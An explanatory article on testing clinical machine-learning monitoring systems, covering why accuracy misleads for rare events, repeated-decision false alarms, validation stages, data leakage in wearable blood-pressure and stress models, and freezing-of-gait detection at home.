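# Testing clinical AI monitoring systems before use: why accuracy alone is not enough

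## What a monitoring system does and what its accuracy figure leaves out

A clinical monitoring system is software that repeatedly scores a patient's signals or records and can raise an alert. Some systems run on a watch and use the pulse at the wrist to look for an irregular heartbeat or high blood pressure. Others use brain recordings or arm movements to detect epileptic seizures. In hospitals, they use the vital signs and test results that nurses and laboratories enter in the electronic record to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Many newer systems use machine learning, meaning developers fit the scoring rule to data from past patients whose outcomes are known.

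Developers often summarize how well a monitoring system works by its accuracy, the percentage of all its decisions that are correct. Even an accuracy of 90% is often not a good reason to start using a system, and much of the explanation is arithmetic.

### From signal to alert

A sensor or a hospital record supplies the data. Software calculates a score from the latest values or from each short piece of a continuous signal. A score above a threshold sets off an alert, and a person then may or may not go to look at the patient.

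The Epic Sepsis Model version 2 is part of the record software that the American company Epic sells to hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the model combines 66 features of the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means more risk, but the score is not a probability. Each hospital picks its own threshold, and when a patient's score passes it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis.

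A lower threshold catches more events, and catches them earlier, but produces more false alerts. Statistics alone can't determine the right threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should depend on the harm of each kind of error. If a model outputs a probability and staff act at 10% risk, they are in effect accepting up to nine false alerts for each true one. That may be acceptable when a false alert means a two-minute check and a miss can be fatal, but unacceptable when each alert leads to surgery.

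A false alert wastes staff time and may also slow the response to the next true alert. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of warnings for low blood pressure during operations, treats alarm fatigue as an established safety concern and cites hospital research in which staff who had experienced more alarms that needed no action responded more slowly.

### The measures

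Judging any of this requires a reference standard, an independent measurement used to decide whether an event really happened. For a seizure alarm it might be a brain recording that a specialist reads; for a blood pressure estimate, an arm cuff. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that the reference standard must not take into account the result of the test being evaluated. When developers compare a test with a method that falls short of a reference standard, the agency wants them to report "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

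Each decision falls into one of four cells when compared with the reference standard. The table below shows these cells for a hypothetical test on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have the event.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 (true positives) | 98 (false positives) | 116 |
| No alert | 2 (false negatives) | 882 (true negatives) | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Most of the usual measures come straight out of these cells:

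- Prevalence is how common the event is in the group under test: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of event-free cases in which the system stays silent: 882 of 980, or 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: 18 plus 882 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), which machine learning papers call precision, is the share of alerts that go with a real event: 18 of 116, or about 15.5%.
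- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, an average that stays close to the lower of the two: about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three more measures need information that the table lacks. The false alarm rate is the number of false alerts per patient per hour or day of monitoring. Lead time is the time between an alert and the event it warns of. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking of the scores and uses no threshold. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability a model produces by 100 would therefore leave the AUROC unchanged, even though the model would then put the sickest patient at almost no risk.

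### Why 90% accuracy can mean 15% correct alerts

If the same system monitors a different group of 1,000 patients, half of whom have the event, it detects 450 of the 500 events and raises 50 false alerts among the other 500 patients. Accuracy is still 90%, but PPV is 450 of 500 alerts, or 90%, compared with 15.5% in the first group. Accuracy is the same because sensitivity and specificity are equal, so the mix of patients does not affect the share of correct decisions. PPV is much lower in the first group because it has 49 event-free patients for every patient with an event, so a 10% error rate among the event-free patients produces far more false alerts than true ones.

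Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

The 2% in the example is realistic. By one estimate, on any given day about two in every 100 patients in ordinary hospital beds deteriorate badly enough to count as an event (about 0.02 events per patient-day). At that prevalence, with sensitivity at 99%, a small drop in specificity from 99% to 96% cuts PPV from about two thirds to one third. In one real case, an 18-year-old blood donor's HIV screening test came back positive. The test had nearly 100% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, but so few young women like her carried the virus at the time that her chance of infection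 after the positive result was only around 4%.

Developers often build and test on balanced data, with about as many events as non-events, because models learn more easily from it. A PPV from such a test is close to meaningless for a ward or a home.

Accuracy has another weakness when events are rare. A system that never alerts is right about all 980 event-free patients, which makes it 98% accurate. Its accuracy is eight points higher than the working system's, even though it detects no events.

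A system with a PPV of 15.5% may still be worth using. At that PPV, there are 98 false alerts for 18 true ones, or a little over five to one, which should satisfy someone willing to accept nine to one. Romero-Brufau and colleagues make a similar case for hospital warning scores, where the response to an alert is a brief assessment. They recommend reporting sensitivity together with either the PPV or the number of alerts per day, so that a hospital can compare the benefit with the workload.

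They also think the AUROC is misleading for rare events, and use two invented scores to show why. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and the second 0.88. At the threshold where its alerts are most often right, the first score detects 85% of events with a PPV of 11%, which means 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. The second detects 70% with a PPV of 30%, for six alerts a day. Many wards would choose the second. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading, since it measures how well the scores separate cases from non-cases and does this properly at any prevalence. But they add that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful, so in practice the two groups are fairly close, and neither would switch a system on because of its AUROC. Van Calster's group is much harsher about the F1 score, which ignores true negatives and is the only one of the 32 measures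 they assessed that fails both of their criteria for a good measure.

### Ninety-six decisions a day

The discussion so far treats each patient as one decision. The FDA guidance does too, and states that its calculations assume no patient contributes more than one sample. Monitoring systems violate that assumption because they assess the same patient repeatedly throughout the day.

A monitoring system that scores a patient every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions per patient per day. If its specificity is 99% per decision, it raises about one false alarm a day for each patient who has no event (1% of 96). Suppose two of 100 hospital patients deteriorate that day. The system has two events to detect and raises about 94 false alarms on the other 98 patients, even though its accuracy per decision is still about 99%.

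Limiting false alarms to one per patient per month would require a specificity of about 99.97%. Systems that make decisions more often would need an even higher specificity. In *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe a wearable that scores 30-second pieces of signal. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a specificity of 90%, which looks respectable in a table, would give 288 false positives a day.

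This calculation counts wrong decisions, which tend to come in clumps. *CG-MambaNet* (2026), a paper on seizure prediction from brain recordings, notes that one brief disturbance in the signal can produce dozens of wrongly flagged windows in a row. With ten-second windows, five minutes of a loose electrode could count as 30 false alarms or as one, depending on whether the software merges neighbouring alarms. The false alarm rate therefore means little without the merging rule. Some products also require an abnormal signal to persist before they raise an alarm. In Apple's large study of irregular heartbeats, as Ding and colleagues describe it, the watch notified its wearer only after five irregular readings in a row within 48 hours. Such a rule removes many chance alarms, but it also delays true alarms and misses short episodes.

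Another common fix is to mute alerts about a patient for several hours after each one. This reduces the workload, but an eight-hour mute after a false alert at noon also blocks a correct alert at 6 p.m.

Because the system scores each patient repeatedly, testers must also choose what to count. They can check whether the system ever alerted for each patient before the event, or whether an event followed each score within, say, eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues call these patient-level and prediction-level evaluation. The results can differ greatly. If errors occurred at random, a system that made 96 decisions a day with 99% specificity per decision would get through the day without a false alarm in only 38% of event-free patients (0.99^96). Both 99% and 38% could therefore be correct specificities for the same system, so a reader needs to know which count a reported figure uses.

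### The sequence of tests

A test result, whatever the measure, applies only to the conditions of that test. Developers and hospitals therefore test in stages, each closer to real use than the last. Each stage has changed the conclusion about at least one real system.

Developers start with internal validation, which tests the model on data from the same source as the training data. They usually hold some patients back for testing or use cross-validation, where they divide the patients into groups, build the model on all groups but one, test it on that one and repeat until each group has been tested. This is mainly to detect overfitting, where the model has learned features peculiar to the training data that do not hold in new data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that a model often looks excellent on its own training data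 and does much worse on other patients, even from the same population. Internal validation only works if the test data are separate from the training data. If parts of one person's recording are in both, the model can score well by learning features specific to that person. This is data leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during its construction.

External validation tests a system on patients from a source that played no part in building it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the testers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. Unlike an internal test, external validation can show the effect of cohort shift. A cohort is a defined group of patients whose data testers or developers use, and cohort shift is a difference between the patients, devices or practices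 a system was built on and those it is later used with. A new hospital is the obvious source of shift, but Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), who work for or hold shares in a maker of such software, add in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that shift also happens within one hospital as its staff, procedures and mix of diseases change. Collins and colleagues dislike the label "validated" because performance varies between places and periods, so no model is ever proven valid permanently.

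A hospital with disappointing results may try local tuning, which means refitting the model on the hospital's past data. This in effect creates a new model, which needs a test on data that the tuning did not use.

External tests mostly run on stored records, which are tidier than live ones. A stored record includes a blood test result whether the laboratory returned it in ten minutes or ten hours. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death after surgery. If it is meant to help before the operation, it must not use anything that staff record during or after it. Prospective validation fixes the system, then tests it on new data as they arrive. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, this stage shows whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

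In hospitals, prospective validation often takes the form of a silent trial, which *The silent trial* defines as running the model on new patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its output. Hiding the output is a precaution, but it also keeps alerts from changing the outcomes they are scored against. If staff act on a correct alert, early treatment may prevent the condition, and the alert is then counted as a false positive. There is no settled way to run these trials. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Adelaide University's announcement of a review its researchers led, reports huge variation in how they are conducted and what they measure.

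The next stage is testing the system where it will be used. A silent trial on a ward already does this for hospital software. A wearable needs in-home validation, which means prospective testing in patients' homes under everyday use. In a clinic, staff fit the sensor and the patient mostly lies still. At home, people exercise, brush their teeth, forget to charge the device and wear the strap too loose. Ding and colleagues show that one healthy person's pulse signal changed shape substantially within 20 minutes of recovery from a hard workout. However, the reference standard is usually worse at home, because a family's diary replaces the specialist's brain recording.

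An impact study tests whether using the system changes care or patient outcomes. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare this with HIV testing, where the accuracy of the test is a separate question from whether testing donated blood reduces infections. Accurate alerts can fail to help if staff already know the patient is getting worse, if the alerts come too late for staff to act, or if no treatment would change the course of the illness. The earlier stages can't detect this because they don't require anyone to act on an alert.

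### Who is left out of the count

Any of these tests can overstate performance if the testers exclude some of the data. For example, ten more patients than the table shows might have had the event while their sensor was loose or their signal was too noisy to score. If the testers drop them as unusable recordings, they report a sensitivity of 18 out of 20, or 90%. But among everyone who wore the device, it detected 18 events out of 30, or 60%. Dropping these recordings distorts the result more than dropping recordings at random would if sick patients are also the ones with bad recordings, which is plausible for any condition that involves shaking or falling.

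Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a real scan for bladder cancer that gave an unclear result in 15% of patients. Excluding the unclear scans gives a specificity of 100% and a PPV of 99%. But doctors would send a patient with an unclear scan for further examination, just as they would after a positive one, and counting the unclear scans as positive lowers specificity to 83% and PPV to 58%. Only about a third of the 1,156 diagnostic studies covered by the reviews that Shinkins and colleagues examined had reported unclear results adequately. The EQUATOR Network's reporting guidance, *Indeterminate results*, cites frequencies of up to 40% for some tests.

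Leaving out whole groups of patients has a similar effect. The FDA guidance describes studies that include only very healthy people and people with severe disease, which leaves out the harder cases in between. A seizure detector tested only on clear seizures and quiet rest would also avoid the hard cases. A bigger study doesn't fix this if the extra patients are selected the same way, though it does make the estimate more precise. With only 20 events, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by five percentage points. The agency asks developers to state how many subjects they planned to test, and how many they tested, analysed and omitted. For unclear results, one option it offers is to calculate everything twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative.

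With wearables, the product itself excludes some of the data. Ding and colleagues note that in the large heart-rhythm studies by Apple, Fitbit and Huawei, the software analysed the pulse only while the wearer was at rest. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the wearer can't tell whether a silent watch has found a normal rhythm or has not measured anything for hours. A sensitivity figure is also hard to interpret without the share of hours that the device scored.

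## Blood pressure and stress from wearable signals: how overfitting goes unnoticed

An arm cuff measures blood pressure only when someone inflates it. A watch or ring that estimated pressure continuously would cover the rest of the day and night. Researchers have published many models for this, often with average errors of only a few millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). Most of these errors were measured in internal validation, and the models often do far worse on new people, usually because of overfitting that the test could not reveal.

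### How a watch or ring estimates pressure

Most wearables use photoplethysmography (PPG), in which a small lamp shines into the skin and a sensor measures how much light comes back. That amount changes with every heartbeat as blood fills the vessels, so PPG tracks blood volume. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026) explains that software has to infer blood pressure from the shape or timing of each pulse.

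The timing methods rely on the speed of the pressure wave that each heartbeat sends down the arteries:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{E h}{2 r \rho}}$$

Here E is the stiffness of the artery wall, h its thickness, r the artery's radius and ρ the density of the blood. Higher blood pressure stiffens the wall, so the wave arrives sooner, even though pressure isn't in the formula. But age, medication and disease also change the stiffness, and thickness and radius differ from person to person, so the same arrival time could mean 115 mm Hg in one person and 140 in another. Pulse shape has the same problem, and it also changes with skin temperature and how firmly the strap presses on the skin.

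A newer approach estimates blood pressure from the finger's electrical resistance, which changes slightly with each pulse. Ha, Sanchez Shiromizu and colleagues (2026), in *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring*, built a ring with eight electrodes that passes a current through the finger and records the resulting voltages on 32 channels. A neural network then converts the changes in resistance into a blood pressure estimate.

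Wearable signals carry a lot of information about who is wearing the sensor. A person's vessel anatomy and the fit of the sensor stay much the same throughout a session, and their resting blood pressure usually stays within a fairly narrow range. A model can therefore score well by identifying the person and returning their usual pressure, without learning how the signal changes when pressure rises, even though a continuous monitor is meant to track such changes.

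### What splitting by recording does to the score

Researchers usually cut long recordings into short windows, often ten seconds, and assign each window to the training set or the test set. If they do this at random (splitting by recording), nearly everyone has windows in both sets. Splitting by person instead keeps all of a person's windows in the same set.

Suppose four people have average systolic pressures (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) of 110, 120, 130 and 140 mm Hg. Each contributes ten windows, five with a pressure 4 mm Hg above that person's average and five with a pressure 4 mm Hg below it. The model has learned to distinguish the four people's pulse shapes, and it always predicts the average pressure in that person's training windows.

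Now the researchers split by recording and hold out one high and one low window from each person. The model is off by exactly 4 mm Hg every time. Its r² is 0.89, because most of the variation in the test set is between people. (r² is the squared correlation between estimates and reference readings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect straight line.) These results would look excellent in a paper, but the model gives each person the same estimate whether their pressure is high or low.

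Then they split by person, training on three people and testing on the fourth, for each person in turn. The model can only match a new pulse to the most similar one it has stored. If the people at 110 and 130 have similar pulses, and so do the people at 120 and 140, every estimate is about 20 mm Hg off. Ignoring the signal and always guessing the average blood pressure of the three training people would be off by only about 13 mm Hg on average.

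Published studies have made this mistake. PPG2ABP, a 2022 model that reconstructs the pressure waveform from PPG, had a reported systolic error of 5.7 mm Hg. According to Potail and colleagues, a later inspection of its published code showed that it assigns overlapping ten-second windows to the training and test sets at random, so the same patient appears in both. A 2019 study on a different set of hospital recordings tested only on people outside the training data and reported an error of 9.4 mm Hg. Among the six studies that Potail and colleagues compare, systolic errors were roughly 9 to 11 mm Hg in the two earliest and about 2 mm Hg in one study from 2024 and another from 2025, but neither of the later two reported keeping the people in the training and test sets separate. A 2023 benchmark by González and colleagues tested models with and without the same people in both sets. Without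 that overlap, most models were only modestly better than always predicting the training average, and some were no better.

*Reassessing the Feasibility of PPG-Based Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Level Estimation* (2026) reports that most published models for estimating blood sugar from the same optical signal also used random splits.

### Stricter tests

When a study is small, splitting the data by person leaves very few people to test on. Leave-one-person-out cross-validation avoids this by testing on each person in turn after training on everyone else. It also gives a score for each person, so a reader can see whether the system fails for some people despite a decent average.

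Information about the test people can still reach the model through choices researchers make around the training, such as rescaling all signals using the highest and lowest values in the whole dataset, or trying twenty models and keeping whichever does best on the test people. These steps have to use data from the training people only. *ExpertoRhythm* (2026), which describes another PPG model, is a good example. It kept each patient's records together, for 942 patients, and set aside a quarter of the data for testing. It chose the model's settings by cross-validation on the rest, computing the rescaling limits from training data each time, and then ran the final model once on the test data. Adjusting the model after seeing that result and running it again would have made the test data part of the tuning.

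A locked test set still shares its sensors, staff and type of patient with the training data. Testing on a separate cohort removes that advantage, but Potail and colleagues found few blood pressure studies that do it. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with a cuff in 26 separate people and found a systolic correlation of 0.96, although a correlation doesn't show that the estimates match the cuff in mm Hg. By contrast, Weber-Boisvert and colleagues trained models on intensive-care recordings and tested them on seated people in a clinic, then did the reverse, and the models lost nearly all their predictive power in both directions. Shen and colleagues compared estimates from wrist recordings in daily life with an arm cuff and found systolic errors of about 14 mm Hg. Some smartwatches only flag possible hypertension and don't estimate blood pressure.

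### The ring on its own participants and on five others

Ha and colleagues tested their ring on 96 healthy volunteers with an average age of 28. The volunteers strained against a closed airway and underwent a cold challenge, both of which change blood pressure, while a finger cuff continuously recorded reference blood pressure. The team set aside five people at random and used the other 91 to develop models in 20 configurations. In the main comparison, the team used 90% of each of these 91 people's data for training and the other 10% for testing.

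The team's highlighted model had an r² of 0.83 for systolic pressure and an average error of 4.7 mm Hg, with 64% of its estimates within 5 mm Hg of the reference. But on the five people set aside, no configuration had an r² above 0.08, average errors were between 13 and 19 mm Hg, and at most 22% of estimates were within 5 mm Hg.

The team's explanation is that the five people's pressures differed from those in the training data by about 2.6 times as much as the original test data did. That probably accounts for some of the error, since every configuration underestimated these people's pressures, by 8 to 16 mm Hg on average. It explains the r² less well, because lowering every estimate by the same amount leaves r² unchanged. Five people is a small test, but the team also retrained all 20 configurations with each person's data kept entirely in either the training set or the test set, and the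 best r² was only 0.32. The team suspects that even the three best models in that test did well by luck, because their training ended early. The supplement also suggests that the rule for stopping training used accuracy on the test data. If so, the test data influenced the choice of the final model, and 0.32 is probably too high.

The ring picks up some information about blood pressure. One of the models had an r² of 0.86 across all participants and 0.62 within individuals. Unlike the model in the invented example, which followed none of the changes within a person, the ring model follows a good part of them, at least within the session that supplied its training data.

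Ha and colleagues defend their main split by arguing that whether a split counts as leakage depends on the claim it supports. They say they wanted to compare inputs and model designs, not to claim a model that works on anyone. That's fair, and they deserve credit for publishing the stricter tests. But they also describe their 0.83 as higher than the 0.77 of a commercial ring. The ring's algorithm was developed on data from 4,185 surgical patients, and its 0.77 comes from a separate validation study of 33 people, so the 0.08 is the closer comparison.

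### Stress from a wristband

Shahriar (2025), in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, used three public datasets from a research wristband that records pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement. The first task was to tell stress from two kinds of exercise, the second to tell students with high exam scores from those with low ones, and the third to tell mental effort from rest. With 80% of the data used for training and 20% for testing, the best accuracies were 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. When each person in turn was left out of training and used for testing, the average accuracies were 0.71, 0.63 and 0.50.

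The accuracy, precision and sensitivity that Shahriar reports for the mental-effort task imply that about 63% of the test windows in the 80/20 split belonged to one class. If the mix was similar in the other test, always naming that class would have beaten the model's accuracy of 0.50. The same calculation for the exam task gives 57%, so the model's accuracy of 0.63 is slightly better than always naming the more common class.

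The gap between the two tests is hard to explain. Shahriar describes the 80/20 split as having "complete subject separation", in which case both tests measure performance on new people and should roughly agree. Leave-one-person-out testing even has slightly more training data. Windows from the same person may have ended up in both the training and test sets. The windows overlap by half, and in the exam task every window from a student has the same label, so a model could get the label right by recognising the student. When Shahriar removed one sensor at a time in another experiment, the full model's accuracy on the stress and exercise data had a standard deviation of only 0.006 across cross-validation folds. This also suggests that the sets shared people, because scores differ so much from person to person that accuracy should vary a lot more if each fold contains different people. Someone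 with the code could check this quickly. Until then, the lower figures are the safer guide to how the wristband would do on a new wearer.

### Why splitting by person may still not be enough

Even with a clean split, a good score may be due to chance, especially in a study with few people. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies in which the sensor data had no connection to the outcome. Each simulated person contributed 8 to 30 windows that resembled one another, and every analysis split the data by person. A statistical test at the usual 5% threshold should give a false positive in about 5% of such studies. When the test counted every window as an independent observation, the false positive rate was 70% to 80%. Adding people didn't lower the rate, because it also added more windows.

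Alve proposes a permutation test instead. Researchers shuffle the outcomes among the people, leave each person's sensor data intact, and rerun the whole analysis. They repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled data score at least as well as the real data. This reduced false findings to between 2.5% and 10%.

The rerun has to include the choice of model. When the simulated researchers picked the best of eight models before shuffling, they got false findings in 24% of studies, compared with 4% when they repeated the choice after every shuffle. These percentages come from only about 25 simulated studies, or roughly six false findings against one. The difference makes sense, though, because trying eight models gives eight chances to get a good score by luck.

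Alve then applied the test to two real datasets. With wrist movement recordings from 55 people, 23 of them with depression, the AUROC was 0.93, and none of 201 shuffled versions reached it. With smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom scored high on a depression questionnaire, the AUROC was 0.64, and nine of 57 shuffled versions did at least as well. In the student data, the AUROC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 depending only on how people were randomly assigned to folds. Every split kept each person's data in a single fold, so a researcher could have reported any of these results in good faith.

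Alve's test needs an outcome that is fixed for each person, such as a diagnosis, so it would not work for blood pressure without changes. It would suit Shahriar's exam task, which has ten independent outcomes, one per student, no matter how many windows each student supplied.

This kind of luck has more effect in small studies, so we would expect them to report higher scores. Mou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of wearable devices in predicting falls in older adults*, pooled 20 studies and found this pattern. Studies with fewer than 100 participants had a pooled AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for larger ones. Sensitivity was almost the same (56% and 55%), but specificity was 91% in the small studies and 85% in the larger ones. Mou and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason.

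Chance and selection could easily produce a gap of 0.07. In Alve's simulation of 40 people with no real effect, the best of eight models had an AUROC of about 0.72 or more in one out of 20 shuffled analyses. However, the fall studies differed in many other ways, including the participants' age and the position of the sensor, and Mou and colleagues found no statistical sign that disappointing studies had gone unpublished. They also attribute better results to machine learning (0.90, against 0.79 without it). Six of the nine studies listed in their table as using classical machine learning or deep learning had fewer than 100 participants, so the same small-study effect may explain some of that advantage.

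### Calibration to each user

Developers of blood pressure wearables can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that many devices only need to work for their own user. The user takes a few cuff readings, and the software adjusts to that person's arteries. On this view, testing on people whose data the model already has is close to the intended use. The physics supports this argument because artery wall thickness and radius vary from person to person, and the evidence supports it up to a point. *Exploring the limitations of blood pressure estimation using the photoplethysmography signal* (2024) noted that methods without calibration generally estimate poorly, and in a benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues, calibration cut the systolic error from 13.9 to 9.0 mm Hg.

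But a random split is a poor test of calibration. A real user supplies a few cuff readings and then goes about their life, whereas the model in the ring study trained on hundreds or thousands of each person's heartbeats, scattered through the same session as the test data. Five of the participants came back months later for five consecutive days, which is much closer to real use. One type of model, fitted separately to each person, had an average waveform error of 4.5 mm Hg in the original sessions and 11.6 on the first day back. Averaged over four types of model, the error without recalibration rose from 11.9 mm Hg on the first day to 22.5 on the fifth. Adding data from the previous four days reduced the fifth-day error only to 20.2, whereas adding some of the fifth day's own data reduced it to 6.6. One participant with huge errors accounts for much of the rise, and one of the more complex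 model types held fairly steady (12.2 to 13.4). Five people are too few to say much more, but for most of these models a calibration seems to have been of little use by the next day.

*Cuffless, calibration-free hemodynamic monitoring with physics-informed machine learning models* (2026) recommends reading a calibrated model's output as a change in pressure since calibration, not as an absolute pressure. The natural baseline for such a model is to repeat the last cuff reading, and a calibrated wearable that can't beat this baseline adds no information beyond the cuff reading.

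Calibration can also cause a leak, even when the training and test sets contain different people. *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) describes data in which the calibration reading is one of the rows the model has to predict. The change in blood pressure since calibration is close to zero in that row by definition, so if another column marks the row, the model can predict zero without using the pulse signal.

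A convincing test would recruit people whose data were not used to train the device, including some with high blood pressure, and give the device only the cuff readings that the product will require. It would run for as long as the maker says a calibration lasts, through sleep, exercise and changes in medication, with regular reference readings. The results should show how well the device agrees with the reference readings within each person, how it compares with repeating the last cuff reading, and what share of readings it rejected.

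Passing the usual standard for blood pressure cuffs would not be enough. That standard commonly requires an average error within 5 mm Hg and a standard deviation of no more than 8 mm Hg. In the invented example, the model that only recognised people would meet both limits on the people it trained on, with an average error of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 mm Hg.

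## Movement sensors in the laboratory and at home: freezing of gait and falls

Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person trying to walk suddenly can't take a proper step. People say it feels as if their feet were glued to the floor. Episodes usually last a few seconds, often start during a turn or in a doorway, and cause many falls. *A machine learning contest enhances automated freezing of gait detection* (Salomon, Gazit and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 65% of people with Parkinson's freeze. Doctors struggle to measure it because it often disappears when they are watching. A sensor worn all day could record episodes that a clinic visit misses. It could also trigger a cue, such as a rhythmic vibration on the foot, that helps the wearer start walking again.

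### How a motion sensor detects freezing

A motion sensor measures movement directly, so it avoids the guesswork of estimating blood pressure from a pulse. It contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration in three directions, and often a gyroscope, which measures how fast the sensor rotates. In normal walking, most of the leg's movement is at 0.5 to 3 cycles per second (Hz). In many freezing episodes the legs tremble at 3 to 8 Hz. A long-standing measure, the freezing index, compares the power of the signal in these two bands:

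$$\text{freezing index} = \frac{\text{power from 3 to 8 Hz}}{\text{power from 0.5 to 3 Hz}}$$

The index rises sharply when trembling replaces steps. In *ParCuR*, Lopes, Carneiro and colleagues (2025) calculate it in software for a small ankle device that vibrates when it detects freezing. Newer systems often omit hand-designed measures and give a neural network short windows of the raw signal, typically two seconds long.

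Some people don't tremble when they freeze. Experts who reviewed the videos for Salomon and colleagues' contest classed about 19% of freezing episodes as motionless. Sensor data from a motionless freeze look much like data from someone stopping to read a letter, because the two events differ in what the person is trying to do.

The usual reference standard for freezing of gait is video that experts review frame by frame, but experts disagree. In Borzì, Demrozi and colleagues (2025), *Freezing of gait detection*, two neurologists counted 125 and 99 episodes in the same videos before settling on 101. They agreed well on how much time people spent frozen while walking, but poorly when people turned on the spot (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A detector that matched one neurologist perfectly would therefore still show errors when scored against the other.

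### What changes at home

In a laboratory, people walk, turn and go through doorways on request. At home they also wash dishes, look for keys and stand around, which gives a detector many more chances to raise false alarms. People were frozen for 40% of the recording in one of the laboratory datasets that Borzì and colleagues used, while Salomon and colleagues cite estimates for daily life from under 1% to 20%. PPV is therefore likely to be lower at home.

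People also tolerate fewer sensors at home, and detection depends heavily on where they are worn. Borzì and colleagues tested sensors on both ankles, the lower back and one wrist in the same people during the same tasks. The AUROC was 0.92 for the left ankle, 0.77 for the lower back and 0.64 for the wrist, where most people already wear a device. The left ankle did slightly better than the right, which the team suspects is because most half-turns went anticlockwise, putting the left leg on the inside. If so, wearing the sensor on the other leg would change the result. A strap that slips round the leg and turns the sensor might also change it.

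Lopes and colleagues estimate that their prototype's battery lasts between two hours and just under four, so it can't yet record for a full day. It misses any freezing that happens while it charges, and those episodes are easily left out of the sensitivity figure.

Recording movement outside the laboratory poses practical problems even with healthy people. For *Robust Assessment of Free-Living Physical Behaviors and Activity Intensity*, Sigcha, Swenne and colleagues (2026) recruited 627 adults without mobility problems to wear thigh and waist sensors for nine days. Thirty-two people didn't produce usable recordings from both sensors at once, and the team dropped another five because the devices' clocks had drifted too far apart. For everyone else, the team corrected a drift of about four seconds a day, which would otherwise have grown to more than half a minute over the nine days, many times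 longer than a typical freeze.

Labelling the data was harder still. Filming 600 people for nine days was impractical, so participants reported their activities when prompted by a phone app. The team kept an answer only if the thigh sensor's own software agreed with it for at least 75% of the period it covered. This left 2,108 hours of labelled data, under 2% of the time people were in the study. The best model needed both sensors to reach an F1 score of 0.75 for distinguishing seven activities, such as sitting, walking and cycling. This score is probably inflated, because the filter removed ambiguous moments and relied on software that used the same thigh signal as the model.

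*Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity* (Zi, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 studies of a simpler task, detecting when someone is exercising at least moderately. It reports that traditional machine learning models lost 6.6% to 12.2% in accuracy and 8.0% to 13.3% in F1 outside the laboratory, though the summary does not make clear whether these are percentage points. It also cites a much bigger drop for one type of model, from above 90% accuracy in the laboratory to about 66% in daily life. But the 66% comes from a study of 31 children with an average age of four, so part of that drop may be due to the different participants.

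### An F1 score of 0.9999

Lin and Grewal (2026), in *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection*, seem to measure directly how much worse freezing detection performs outside the laboratory. They trained a neural network to label two-second windows as freezing or not. Its F1 score was 0.9999 on laboratory recordings from 10 people and 0.55 on recordings from 35 people, which they describe as daily life at home. They call this an 83% gap and attribute it to the move from the laboratory to the real world.

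Lin and Grewal trained and tested models within each dataset separately, leaving out one person at a time, so no model trained on laboratory data was tested on home data. This design can show that one dataset is harder than the other, but it can't show how well a laboratory model would work in someone's home.

The 83% figure is also misleading because it divides the difference between the scores by the lower one. Measured from the laboratory score, the drop is 45%. Lin and Grewal call the drop an "83% reduction" in their discussion, but a reduction that large would leave an F1 of 0.17.

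Prevalence accounts for a good part of the remaining difference. Freezing filled 59.8% of the laboratory model's windows and 17.9% of the second model's. If freezing were as common in the second model's data as in the laboratory data, and the model kept the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, its F1 would be about 0.75. This figure is rough because it is calculated from averages across people. The laboratory model also used two sensors, on the ankle and thigh, while the second model used one.

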